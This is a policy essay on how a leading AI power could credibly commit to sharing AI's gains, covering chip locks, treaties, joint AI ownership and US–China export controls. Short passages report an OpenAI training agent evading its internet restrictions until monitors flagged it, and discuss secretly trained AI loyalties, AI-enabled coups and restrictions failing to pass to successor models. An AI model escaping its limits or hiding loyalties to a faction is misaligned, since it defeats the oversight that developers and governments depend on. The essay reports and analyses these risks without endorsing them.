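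The veto looks like the most useful of the chip proposals for enforcing a continuing promise to share, since the laggard could respond to a missed payment without attacking anyone. But a laggard that can switch off all the leader's chips could also extort far more than the agreed share. The two sides could reduce this danger by restricting the veto to chips that earn only slightly more than that share. The arrangement would then resemble holding chips abroad as escrow, except that no host country would have to seize them.

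The leader would also worry about theft, because breaking into a single secure chip might be enough to steal a powerful model. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine about one finished device in a thousand. That would give them a 63% chance of picking at least one faulty device if someone had slipped in 1,000, but only about a 1% chance if there were ten. Random inspection is therefore much better at catching large-scale cheating than at protecting one valuable model, which would depend on other defences such as tracking the chips and guarding the factories.

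Petrie and colleagues say that reaching a very high standard of security and developing the checks could take "several years". They expect early versions to be less secure. Governments would also have to deal with the ordinary AI chips already in use. If the leader became dominant within two or three years, the technology could easily come too late.

Even a finished system might not keep a dominant leader in an agreement. Petrie and colleagues calculate that states would stay in a general agreement on AI if leaving gave them at most a 75% chance of winning the race, racing carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and they considered winning not much more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance. As a rough illustration, if the agreement is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0, leaving is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, about the same as staying. A leader with a 95% chance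 of winning would expect about 1.28 from leaving, so it would leave.

The leader could still break its promise by making chips without the locks that enforce the promise. No country can currently make the most advanced chips alone, and building a separate supply chain would take time. Secure chips would therefore give the laggard some warning, which is most useful if the laggard can still catch up.

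### Weapons that work only in defence

A state could also rule out attacking first by building weapons that fire only after their sensors detect an attack. Patell and Guest call these weapons active shields, and the engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in 1987. Nuclear powers already fit some weapons with locks that stop officers from launching them without authorisation, but these locks do not restrain the government.

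Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the leader's arsenal and the rival could inspect them. They would also have to be hard to fool, because the leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and the rival might disguise a real attack to keep them locked. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit would be simpler, because a missile that shuts down on entering a rival's airspace only has to detect its location. But it could not retaliate there either, so the leader would give up some of its deterrent.

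Missile interceptors are defensive weapons, yet Aarne and Petrie include advanced missile defence among the technologies that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defence by treaty in 1972 for much the same reason, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Active shields could therefore make a laggard less secure unless the two sides also limited how many the leader built.

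Aarne and Petrie also imagine drones that refuse to take part in offensive missions, but call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report. Neither proposal would help enforce a promise to share, because a country can be safe from the leader's drones and still receive nothing from the leader's AI.

### Automatic penalties

The leader could also agree to an automatic penalty. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if there is credible evidence that their owner has launched a first strike. Enforcement would then not depend on finding a country willing to risk punishing a dominant power.

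They compare it to a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under that clause, any party could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, and the sanctions came back. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that even an automatic legal penalty needs governments to carry it out.

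A physical switch doesn't need governments to cooperate, but it makes mistakes more dangerous. An enemy that faked evidence of a first strike could turn off the leader's defences. Human checks reduce that risk, but they can take hours, and an AI-enabled first strike might be over by then. When an OpenAI agent in training got round its internet restrictions in September 2026, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, according to Mint, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

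Automatic penalties may suit a promise to pay money better than an assurance not to attack. A bank can confirm that a payment hasn't arrived, and waiting a week to make sure does no harm. The penalty can also be mild, such as slowing a tenth of the leader's chips until it pays. Such a rule would be much harder to write for promises of AI services or medicines, because the two sides could disagree about whether what arrived was good enough.

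### An AI system with two owners

Rivals could build one AI system together and have it divide the benefits, instead of trying to bind the leader's AI. They would have to tell it how much weight to give each owner's interests. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that if two owners have different beliefs about the world, fixed weights, even equal ones, can leave both expecting less than they would with weights that can change.

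In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but both prefer this bet to an even split because each expects to win it.

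More generally, the system should multiply each owner's weight by the probability the owner had assigned to what happened. Suppose the United States and China start with equal weights, and each year something happens that the same government had thought 60% likely and the other 40% likely. The table shows the result, assuming each government values its share of the gains in proportion to the square root of that share.

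| Years in which the first government was right | Weight on the first government | Weight on the second | Second government's share of that year's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 31% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% | 16% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% | 8% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 2% |

After five years of modest disagreement, an equal partnership would have become almost a monopoly without anyone cheating. The losing government would have agreed to the rule because it expected to be right. It would now have good reason to regret agreeing, and perhaps to seize the data centre.

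The owners could insist on a fixed split, or guarantee each other a minimum share. In the cake example, the fixed split gives each of them about a quarter less than they had expected, which seems reasonable in exchange for a stable agreement between nuclear powers. The two governments might also come to agree about the future, and then the weights would stop shifting.

Joint ownership is more directly suited than the other proposals to a promise to share, since the system itself would hand out the gains. The system would prevent an attack only if it also controlled the weapons. Critch and Russell work out which instructions the owners should prefer, but not how to stop one owner from taking over the system, which would still require something like secure chips.

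### Hidden systems and later inventions

Patell and Guest point out that before a rival can rely on such restrictions, it has to believe that the AI systems it knows about have the promised limits and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. The second is harder to prove. It might require tracking most of the leader's computing power, which the leader would resist because inspectors could learn military and commercial secrets.

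Even a small gap in the tracking could matter a great deal, because on 80,000 Hours' estimate, the United States would need to hide only about 6% of its AI chips to have as much computing power in secret as China has in total. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of chip factories, chips and large data centres, with intelligence agencies looking for anything missing. This should be good at finding a huge secret project, but less good at finding a modest one that could still do research.

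Research creates a further problem because limits on a model don't apply to the inventions it helps to make. A model that refuses to design weapons might still help scientists develop better underwater sensors for studying the ocean, and the navy could then use those sensors to look for submarines. Preventing this would mean banning a wide range of useful research, which would leave the leader with fewer benefits to share.

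The restrictions also have to pass from one generation of AI to the next. A model that complies with a treaty might help build a successor that doesn't. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on a successor that lacks the same restrictions. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the restrictions on intact, they would have only a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. AI companies now release several generations a year.

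### Rules that nobody can change

Patell and Guest warn that a method of permanently fixing an AI system's behaviour would itself be dangerous if it worked. Many safety researchers want people to be able to correct an AI system that turns out to have the wrong goals, and a permanent guarantee would remove that ability. A government could also use the method to fix its own ideology in place, or the two powers could fix a division of the world that suits only them. Either arrangement would be harder to undo than a bad treaty, which can collapse.

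One compromise is to allow only changes that both sides approve. This would protect the laggard from a leader that rewrote the rules alone, but either side could refuse to approve an urgent repair until it received a concession. Petrie and colleagues suggest that secure chips might have to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or stop working. If the two governments quarrelled and stopped signing updates, the chips that ran their hospitals and banks could stop working. Aarne and Petrie's plan includes a basic set of rules for the chips to fall back on, but governments would have to agree on those rules while they still knew very little about what the most advanced systems could do.

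## Are promises by democracies more credible?

No government can yet build a promise into AI that it couldn't later remove, so a laggard would also have to judge the political system behind the promise. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want democracies to lead in AI, and many political scientists think democracies are better at keeping their word. A Chinese official could reply that democracies are less reliable than China because their policies can change after every election.

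### The argument for a democratic advantage

Before the revolution of 1688, English kings forced subjects to lend to them and repaid late or not at all. In 1672, Charles II suspended payments to his bankers. After the revolution, Parliament controlled taxes and spending. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that lenders then trusted the government because the king could no longer change the terms of a loan by himself. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate it paid fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the 1730s.

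Charles Lipson extended this reasoning to treaties in his 2003 book *Reliable Partners*. He argued that democracies debate policy in public, so their partners can see a reversal coming. New governments usually accept the commitments they inherit, and courts and legislatures make abrupt changes difficult.

Leaders may also lose support at home if they break their word. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis in which either of two leaders can attack, escalate or back down at any point. A leader who backs down loses domestic support, and this loss, called an audience cost, grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. The leader with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, which suggests that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly than dictatorships.

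These arguments apply less well to a promise made to a foreign rival. England's lenders had allies in Parliament, and the political scientist David Stasavage has argued that the government's credit depended heavily on whether the party that favoured lenders was in power. A laggard would have no such party in the leader's legislature. Fearon's model is about threats, and voters who dislike a president for backing down from a rival won't necessarily dislike him for giving that rival less money than he promised.

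### Blocking a reversal and blocking a payment

Giving many bodies a veto protects a promise only if keeping it requires no further decision. Suppose five bodies, such as the two houses of Congress, the president and two important committees, must all agree to change a policy. If each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing to cancel a standing payment to China, there is only a 3% chance that they cancel it. But if the payment needs fresh approval every year, and each body is 90% likely to approve it, the chance that all five do so in a given year is only 59%.

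A democracy that wants others to believe its promise should therefore make the payments automatic. The United States already does this for some foreign governments. In 2024 Congress committed about $7 billion over 20 years to Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau, and most of that money doesn't depend on yearly votes, though a later Congress could repeal the law. The sum is also tiny by American standards, and the United States gets exclusive military access to a large part of the Pacific in return.

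### What alliances show

Researchers have mostly tested democratic reliability on military alliances. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that states kept about 75% of their commitments from 1816 to 1944 when war came. Nondemocracies were more likely to break their commitments, but so were major powers and states whose power or way of making policy had changed since they made the commitment. If the United States had just become dominant through AI, it would be a major power whose strength had changed enormously, so its democratic institutions would have to offset both of those risks.

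Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the data to 2003 in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018), and found that states had kept only 50% of their commitments. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. The rate for nonaggression pacts, which most resemble the leader's promise to leave its rivals alone, was 37%. These rates cover only promises tested by war, so they leave out any pact that helped to prevent one.

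Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, found that democracies were less likely than other states to help an ally at war. They suggest that changing majorities bring in leaders who don't want to keep their predecessors' promises. The usual evidence that democracies are more reliable is that their alliances last longer, but an alliance can last for decades without anyone asking a member to fight.

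That explanation looks weaker beside the results of *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009), which examined alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. In nondemocracies, alliances were more likely to end before their scheduled dates when a new leader relied on different groups in society from the previous leader, but in democracies such changes had no effect. The two studies measure different things, since keeping an alliance in force usually demands much less than fighting for it. A promise to share is more like a promise to fight, because the leading power has to hand something over.

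Democracies may also look reliable because they choose their promises carefully. *Careful Commitments* examined alliances from 1815 to 2003 and found that democracies tend to accept limited obligations they expect to be able to meet, such as a duty to consult. An American promise to "consult on sharing the benefits of AI" would be easy to keep but worth little to China.

Other work gives more weight to circumstances than to the type of government. *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously* (Gibler and Nieman) finds that democracies were no more reliable than other allies after accounting for each state's level of development. It also finds that alliances formed during conflicts were particularly unreliable, so an AI deal made in a last-minute crisis may also be unreliable. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* (Nieman and Gibler 2023) cites Poland, which raised its military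 budget by 60% after Russia invaded Ukraine, even though President Biden had promised to defend every inch of NATO territory. A rival has more reason than a democratic ally to hedge against an American promise.

The evidence suggests that democracies are modestly better at keeping existing alliances when their leaders change. It gives much less reason to think they will keep expensive promises, and it concerns alliances, which are promises to friends rather than rivals.

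### Would anyone punish the leader?

There is some evidence that the public dislikes broken promises of restraint. Levy, McKoy and colleagues found in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that Americans disapproved more of a president who entered a foreign conflict after promising to stay out. But a later attempt to replicate this result failed, so the penalty may depend on the period and the conflict.

Foreigners may also lose trust in a country that departs from its commitments. In a survey experiment that Patell and Guest cite, 1,515 American adults read in May 2024 about a large future military build-up by either China or Japan. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This information lowered belief in China's future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of people likely to believe them fell by 18 percentage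 points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by only 0.16 points, and the 5-percentage-point drop in the share of believers was not statistically significant.

This is decent evidence that a broken assurance damages a country's reputation, since the build-up was the same in both versions. But breaking the assurance made no clear difference to people's willingness to work with either government. An AI leader could tolerate foreigners' distrust if they kept buying its services. The smaller penalty for Japan suggests that America's allies might also forgive it for cheating China, though the experiment didn't include them.

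None of these experiments offered people money to overlook the broken promise. In the earlier example, the leader's output reached $300 trillion and it gave its rival 5% of that. If the leader were the United States and it kept the $15 trillion, it could pay every American about $44,000 a year. Output per person would be close to $900,000, so some voters might think keeping the country's word was worth giving up 5% of that. But a president who defended the transfer would very likely face opponents who promised voters the money.

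*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) points out that a leader's fear of his own voters sends no signal if people in the rival country don't recognise it. A president who staked his reputation on sharing AI's benefits would not reassure officials in Beijing who think American voters care mainly about prices.

### American exits from agreements

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but doesn't say who can end one. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, Senator Barry Goldwater and others sued him. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding whether Carter had the power. Presidents have since left other treaties on their own authority. In 2002 the US left the treaty limiting missile defence, and in 2019 it left the one banning medium-range missiles after accusing Russia of breaking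 it.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was easier still to leave because President Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. During the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was meeting its main nuclear obligations. The United States has also joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice.

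These are prominent cases, and the United States has stayed in many less famous agreements. It also left several treaties openly, with the required notice, which is better than cheating in secret. But six months' notice, as in the missile defence treaty, would hardly help a laggard that had abandoned its AI programme years earlier. Congress can also make leaving harder. A 2023 law bars the president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, although no court has tested it.

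### Who can order an attack

Congress's power to declare war may do little to make an American promise not to attack more credible. Patell and Guest describe how little it restrains a president in practice. Under the War Powers Resolution, the president has to report the use of force to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves it. The Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya in 2011 didn't amount to "hostilities", so the 60-day limit didn't apply. The Trump administration also said it didn't need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. An AI-enabled first strike might be over within 48 hours, before the president had to report it.

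Congress has even less control over covert action. The president normally has to notify the intelligence committees beforehand, but in extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight senior members of Congress. He can also inform the committees afterwards, as long as he does so "in a timely fashion". New weapons developed with AI might belong to a secret programme that very few legislators know about.

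Patell and Guest suggest tightening these exceptions and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The wording would need care, because one past bill covered only combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A quick attack by AI systems could fall outside that definition, both because it would be short and because AI systems may not count as members of the armed forces.

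The American system of checks is therefore poorly suited to a bargain in which the United States leads in AI and shares the benefits. Dozens of people could stop a payment to China, but in an emergency the president could order an attack on China almost alone.

### Preventive wars by democracies

Randall Schweller claimed in a 1992 article that democracies don't start preventive wars, because voters are unwilling to make sacrifices for a war against a danger that may never arrive. He expected a declining democracy to make concessions to a rising democracy and to seek allies against a rising dictatorship. If he is right, China could respond to a broken American promise by restarting its AI programme without much fear of an American attack.

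His claim is mainly about contests between great powers, so the invasion of Iraq doesn't directly refute it. Even so, the invasion gives little reason to rely on democratic checks. In October 2002 the House of Representatives authorised the use of force by 296 votes to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23, and most Americans supported the invasion when it began. In a 2008 article, *Preventive War and Democratic Politics*, Jack Levy rejected the idea that democracies are generally averse to preventive war.

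Voters may accept a preventive war if they expect it to be short and the enemy looks threatening. Democracies have probably avoided attacking large nuclear powers because they would suffer heavy losses, and an AI lead might reduce those losses.

### What makes Chinese promises more or less credible

China has no elections that could replace the ruling party, and its leaders can plan for decades. In the earlier model, a state keeps paying if the yearly cost is no more than the yearly value of its partner's cooperation multiplied by the discount factor. If that cooperation is worth 30 a year, a patient government with a discount factor of 0.95 will pay up to 28.5, while an impatient one with a factor of 0.7 will pay up to 21. Patience therefore helps, but if dominance cuts the value of cooperation to 10, the limits fall to 9.5 and 7, and neither government will pay the promised 20.

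China's party leadership could also pay a foreign country every year without winning a difficult vote. The same concentration of power would let it stop the payments just as easily, and Chinese courts answer to the party. Outsiders would see little of the debate before a decision to stop.

Dictators may also be punished for breaking their word. Weeks (2008) argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that most authoritarian leaders depend on powerful colleagues who can remove them. This restrains a leader if those colleagues can organise without being caught, disapprove of what he did and would keep their own positions after he fell. Foreigners must also be able to see that he is vulnerable. Weeks found that democracies were no better at signalling resolve in military disputes than most autocracies. The main exceptions were regimes built around one person, some monarchies and unstable governments.

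China looked more like Weeks's accountable autocracies in the 1990s and 2000s, when its leaders shared power and handed it over after about ten years. Xi Jinping has since abolished the presidency's term limits, taken a third term as party leader and removed many senior generals. His colleagues are probably less able to punish him than his predecessors' colleagues were. Even if they could, they might not want to punish him for breaking a promise to the United States. American voters might be equally reluctant to punish a president for breaking one to China.

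One-party rule doesn't prevent policy changes either. China under Mao gave large amounts of aid to Albania and Vietnam. Within two years of his death in 1976, China had cut off both, and in 1979 it invaded Vietnam. Both countries had quarrelled with China, so the change of leader was not the only cause, but the cases fit Leeds and colleagues' finding about new leaders in nondemocracies. Xi is 73, so a twenty-year promise would almost certainly extend past his rule, and he has no obvious successor.

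China's record is mixed. The political scientist Taylor Fravel found that China offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often accepting less than half of the contested land. Many of the resulting border agreements have lasted, including those with much weaker neighbours. China has also promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and has kept that promise, though no war has tested it.

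Hong Kong is the most worrying precedent for a country that is behind in AI. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that the city's way of life would remain unchanged for 50 years after it returned to Chinese rule in 1997. In 2020 Beijing imposed a security law that Britain called a clear breach of the treaty. Beijing denies this and says the law is an internal matter. Hong Kong's economy was about 18% as large as the mainland's in 1997 and less than 3% as large by 2020, so China had much less to lose by tightening control. Britain had no way to enforce the treaty. An AI leader could come to depend less on its rival in the same way, and much faster.

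Neither system has a clear overall advantage. An American promise is easier to monitor and, if Congress makes the payments automatic, harder to cancel quietly. A Chinese promise is less exposed to elections and budget fights, but it depends more on one man and on whoever replaces him.

### Would the leader's political system survive?

The checks on both governments depend on rulers needing other people's cooperation. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove that need. Someone who wants to seize power today has to persuade soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, or at least not to resist. If AI systems loyal to the head of government or the head of a company replaced these people, that leader could seize power without their cooperation.

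Davidson and his colleagues describe two further dangers. A developer could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to it before the army buys them, and that loyalty might persist in later generations of AI. A small group with exclusive access to the best models could also use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military networks before anyone else had comparable help. They think these dangers exist even in established democracies, where elections and a professional army have made coups very rare.

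A coup would be an extreme case of the type-shift problem. It would also be the kind of change in policymaking that Leeds found had preceded many broken alliances. A laggard that trusted the United States because of Congress, the courts and the press would have to consider whether those institutions would still constrain the government once the country had won the AI race.

The problem is much the same in China. Weeks notes that Khrushchev's colleagues were able to remove him in 1964 partly because he didn't control the KGB, the Soviet secret police, and so didn't learn of their plans. A Chinese leader with AI systems that watched every senior official and reported only to him would be very hard to remove, so he would have even less reason to fear his colleagues' reaction to a broken promise.

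Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments and companies forbid AI systems to help with coups, let outside experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and give several branches of government access to the strongest models. A leading country would have good reasons to adopt these protections for its own citizens' sake. They would also make its promises somewhat easier to believe, if foreigners could see that the protections were real. The United States could let foreigners see more than China could, because it already has public hearings and independent courts, but neither country would want its rival inspecting the AI that runs its army.

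## Do chip export controls and AI access policies signal an intention to share?

The United States and China can each treat the other's current choices about AI as evidence of what it would do with a lasting lead. Since 2022 the United States has repeatedly changed its rules on who may buy its best chips. Chinese companies have published many of their best models, while their government has restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers need.

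### When conduct is informative

*Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends that the United States start making and keeping promises in the next few years to share AI's benefits, so that other governments have a record to consult when the stakes are higher. That record is evidence of US intentions only if a state that intended to hoard the benefits would probably have acted differently.

Suppose a laggard thinks the leader is equally likely to be a sharer, which intends to share, or a hoarder, which does not. When the leader acts, the laggard compares how likely each type was to take that action. If a sharer would take it 60% of the time and a hoarder 50% of the time, the laggard's estimate that the leader intends to share should rise from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. The chances in the table are invented.

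| What the leader does | Chance if it intends to share | Chance if it intends to hoard | Laggard's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies its rival the best chips | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Sells its rival older chips | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Sends free medicine to poor countries that can offer nothing in return | 70% | 35% | 67% |
| Gives its rival an unrestricted copy of its best model | 20% | 2% | 91% |

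Denying chips to rivals may give them little evidence about whether the leader intends to share. Supporters of an AI entente want a lead first and sharing later, so a sincere leader following their plan would withhold chips, as would a hoarder that never intended to share. Selling older chips is also weak evidence, because a hoarder could do the same once it knew that this reassured rivals. Giving rivals its best model would be stronger evidence, because a hoarder would lose what it wanted to keep.

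### American controls from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for selling advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. The department gave military reasons, including China's use of supercomputers to develop weapons. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

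The department tightened the controls in October 2023 to cover slower chips that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed to stay within the first limits. It also required licences for exports to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. In December 2024 it extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need, more types of chipmaking equipment and about 140 more organisations.

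The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, issued in Biden's last week in office, came closest to being an American plan for distributing AI worldwide. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and about 20 others could buy practically none. Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Israel and Poland, faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 top chips up to 2027, which governments and companies could raise or avoid by accepting security conditions. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

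In principle, a country in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier could earn better access to chips through good behaviour. *Sharing the AI Windfall* discusses a similar exchange in O'Keefe's proposal "Chips for Peace", where coalition members accept safety rules and receive benefits to offset the burden. But the Diffusion Rule offered countries a chance to buy chips without giving them a share of what the chips produced.

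The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". According to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the department suspended enforcement that May but did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

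### Selling American AI

In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to help American companies export complete packages of AI technology, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The government would help foreign buyers with financing. The order's stated purpose is to reduce other countries' reliance on AI from America's adversaries and secure the "continued technological dominance" of the United States. The programme offers sales and loans, so a country that can't afford them gets little from it.

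Policy on sales to China changed more often. In April 2025 the administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions that followed in January 2026. The Commerce Department would review each application, laboratories in the United States would test the chips, and a 25% tariff would apply as the chips passed through the country. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, so China could buy at most a third of the two countries' combined total.

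Beijing responded to the offer by restricting imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. Financial Express reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. In November it stopped shipping them and did not explain why.

In early December 2026, American policy still allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese companies, although it was not selling any. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* notes that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred. Trump suggested in November that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. At a Senate hearing on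 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting restricted chips into China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had legally avoided the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. Before the United States acted, the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggling, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*.

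A rule that took effect on 19 November largely closes this route. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides computing power above a set limit to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is low, at roughly 760 H200s. Exporters also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for approved companies.

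The rule applies even to chips that a foreign data centre has already bought and installed. If the owner starts renting them to a large Chinese customer, it needs American permission. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export controls, so companies that had relied on this advice now faced different rules. The rule also weakens proposals to make a promise credible by keeping the leader's chips abroad. A host country can still physically seize the chips, but the leader claims legal authority over how the host uses them.

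The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), described the United States in its announcement as committed to the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Five days later, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. Mollman (2026) reported that the president had not told his officials about the idea and that he singled out a planned data centre in Finland, a US ally. The tax may never be imposed, since he gave no details and only Congress can impose taxes. But a foreign government that had planned its economy around American data centres would have reason to worry.

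### Access to the strongest models

The November rule also removed the control on model weights that the Diffusion Rule had introduced, so American companies now make most decisions about which foreigners can use their models. In 2024, OpenAI blocked access to its developer service from mainland China. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. Both sell their ordinary models in most other countries.

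Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra without the usual safeguards, which is more access than an ordinary customer gets. This helped the British government learn what such a model could do to its networks. But the institute got this access to look for dangers, which also helps OpenAI, and Britain has exchanged secrets with the United States for decades. So a rival can't infer that it would get similar access, let alone that a dominant leader would let it use such a model freely.

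### China's models and institutions

Chinese companies have given away many more of their best AI models than American companies have. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests, under a licence that lets anyone copy, alter or sell it. Other Chinese developers followed. American companies have also published open models, but the leading companies have not published their strongest ones.

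Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't take it back. A hospital in Kenya can keep using a Chinese model it has downloaded, whatever Beijing later decides. By releasing open models, Chinese companies have done more to give other countries lasting access to AI than either the US or Chinese government has promised to do.

It is less clear that Chinese companies would release their models openly if they were ahead. A company that trails its competitors gains a lot from open release, because it attracts developers and makes it harder for the leaders to charge high prices. Alibaba has published many models but kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, closed when it launched in September 2025. Companies also make these decisions themselves, and the Chinese government could stop open releases if it came to see the models as strategic assets. The United States could end the practice too.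 Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that Chinese developers fear Washington will restrict or ban their open models.

The Chinese government's main offer is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, with its headquarters perhaps in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and said China would share its experience and products with other countries, especially developing ones. This is attractive to governments that the Diffusion Rule had put in the middle tier. But China gives up little by proposing an organisation. The proposal would become a serious signal if China gave the members power over something it would prefer to control alone, such as its most advanced models.

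China's policy on minerals shows how it treats an advantage it already has. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, after Biden expanded the chip controls. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use all three. China restricted seven rare earth elements in April 2025, during the tariff war, and added more that October. The October rules covered buyers in every country and foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American chip controls reach goods made abroad. China suspended many of these measures after Trump and Xi agreed to a truce at the end of October 2025.

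China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It has used that position for bargaining, as the United States has used chips. Based on these records, a country behind in AI has little reason to expect that either China or the United States would leave a stronger form of leverage unused.

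### What the controls might mean

The most worrying interpretation of the American controls is that they are a bid for domination. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead and Trump's order on exports both support this interpretation. The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) quotes a White House summary in which Trump says, "Whoever wins SI wins" (SI stands for super intelligence, his preferred term). Chinese officials have seen the controls as a bid for domination from the start. In October 2022 a foreign ministry spokeswoman accused the United States of abusing export controls to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony".

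Politicians often talk about winning, and ordinary security policy explains most of the controls on China without assuming any plan for the world after AGI. The United States restricted sales of military technology to communist countries throughout the Cold War, and it had an arms embargo on China long before anyone trained large models. A government that had never thought about sharing the benefits of AGI would probably have blocked AI chips too.

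Ordinary security policy explains less well how Washington has treated countries that don't threaten it. The Diffusion Rule limited sales to Poland, a NATO member. Under the November rule, American companies can take advanced chips to Malaysia or Brazil without a licence if the exporters report the shipments, while local companies need one. American officials can reasonably answer that American companies are easier to supervise, but the rule still gives Malaysia access to AI through data centres that Americans own.

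Neither Biden nor Trump publicly offered China a share of the gains from AGI, which a laggard would need to see before believing that the chip controls were a step towards a settlement. Supporters of an entente could argue that the controls allow time to negotiate one, and some of Washington's conduct fits this. NDTV Profit describes a tacit understanding in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying minerals. CNA reports that Trump put off tougher chip limits before meeting Xi in November 2026, and told reporters that you don't want to insult China just before you get there. In both cases, though, the two countries were bargaining over trade.

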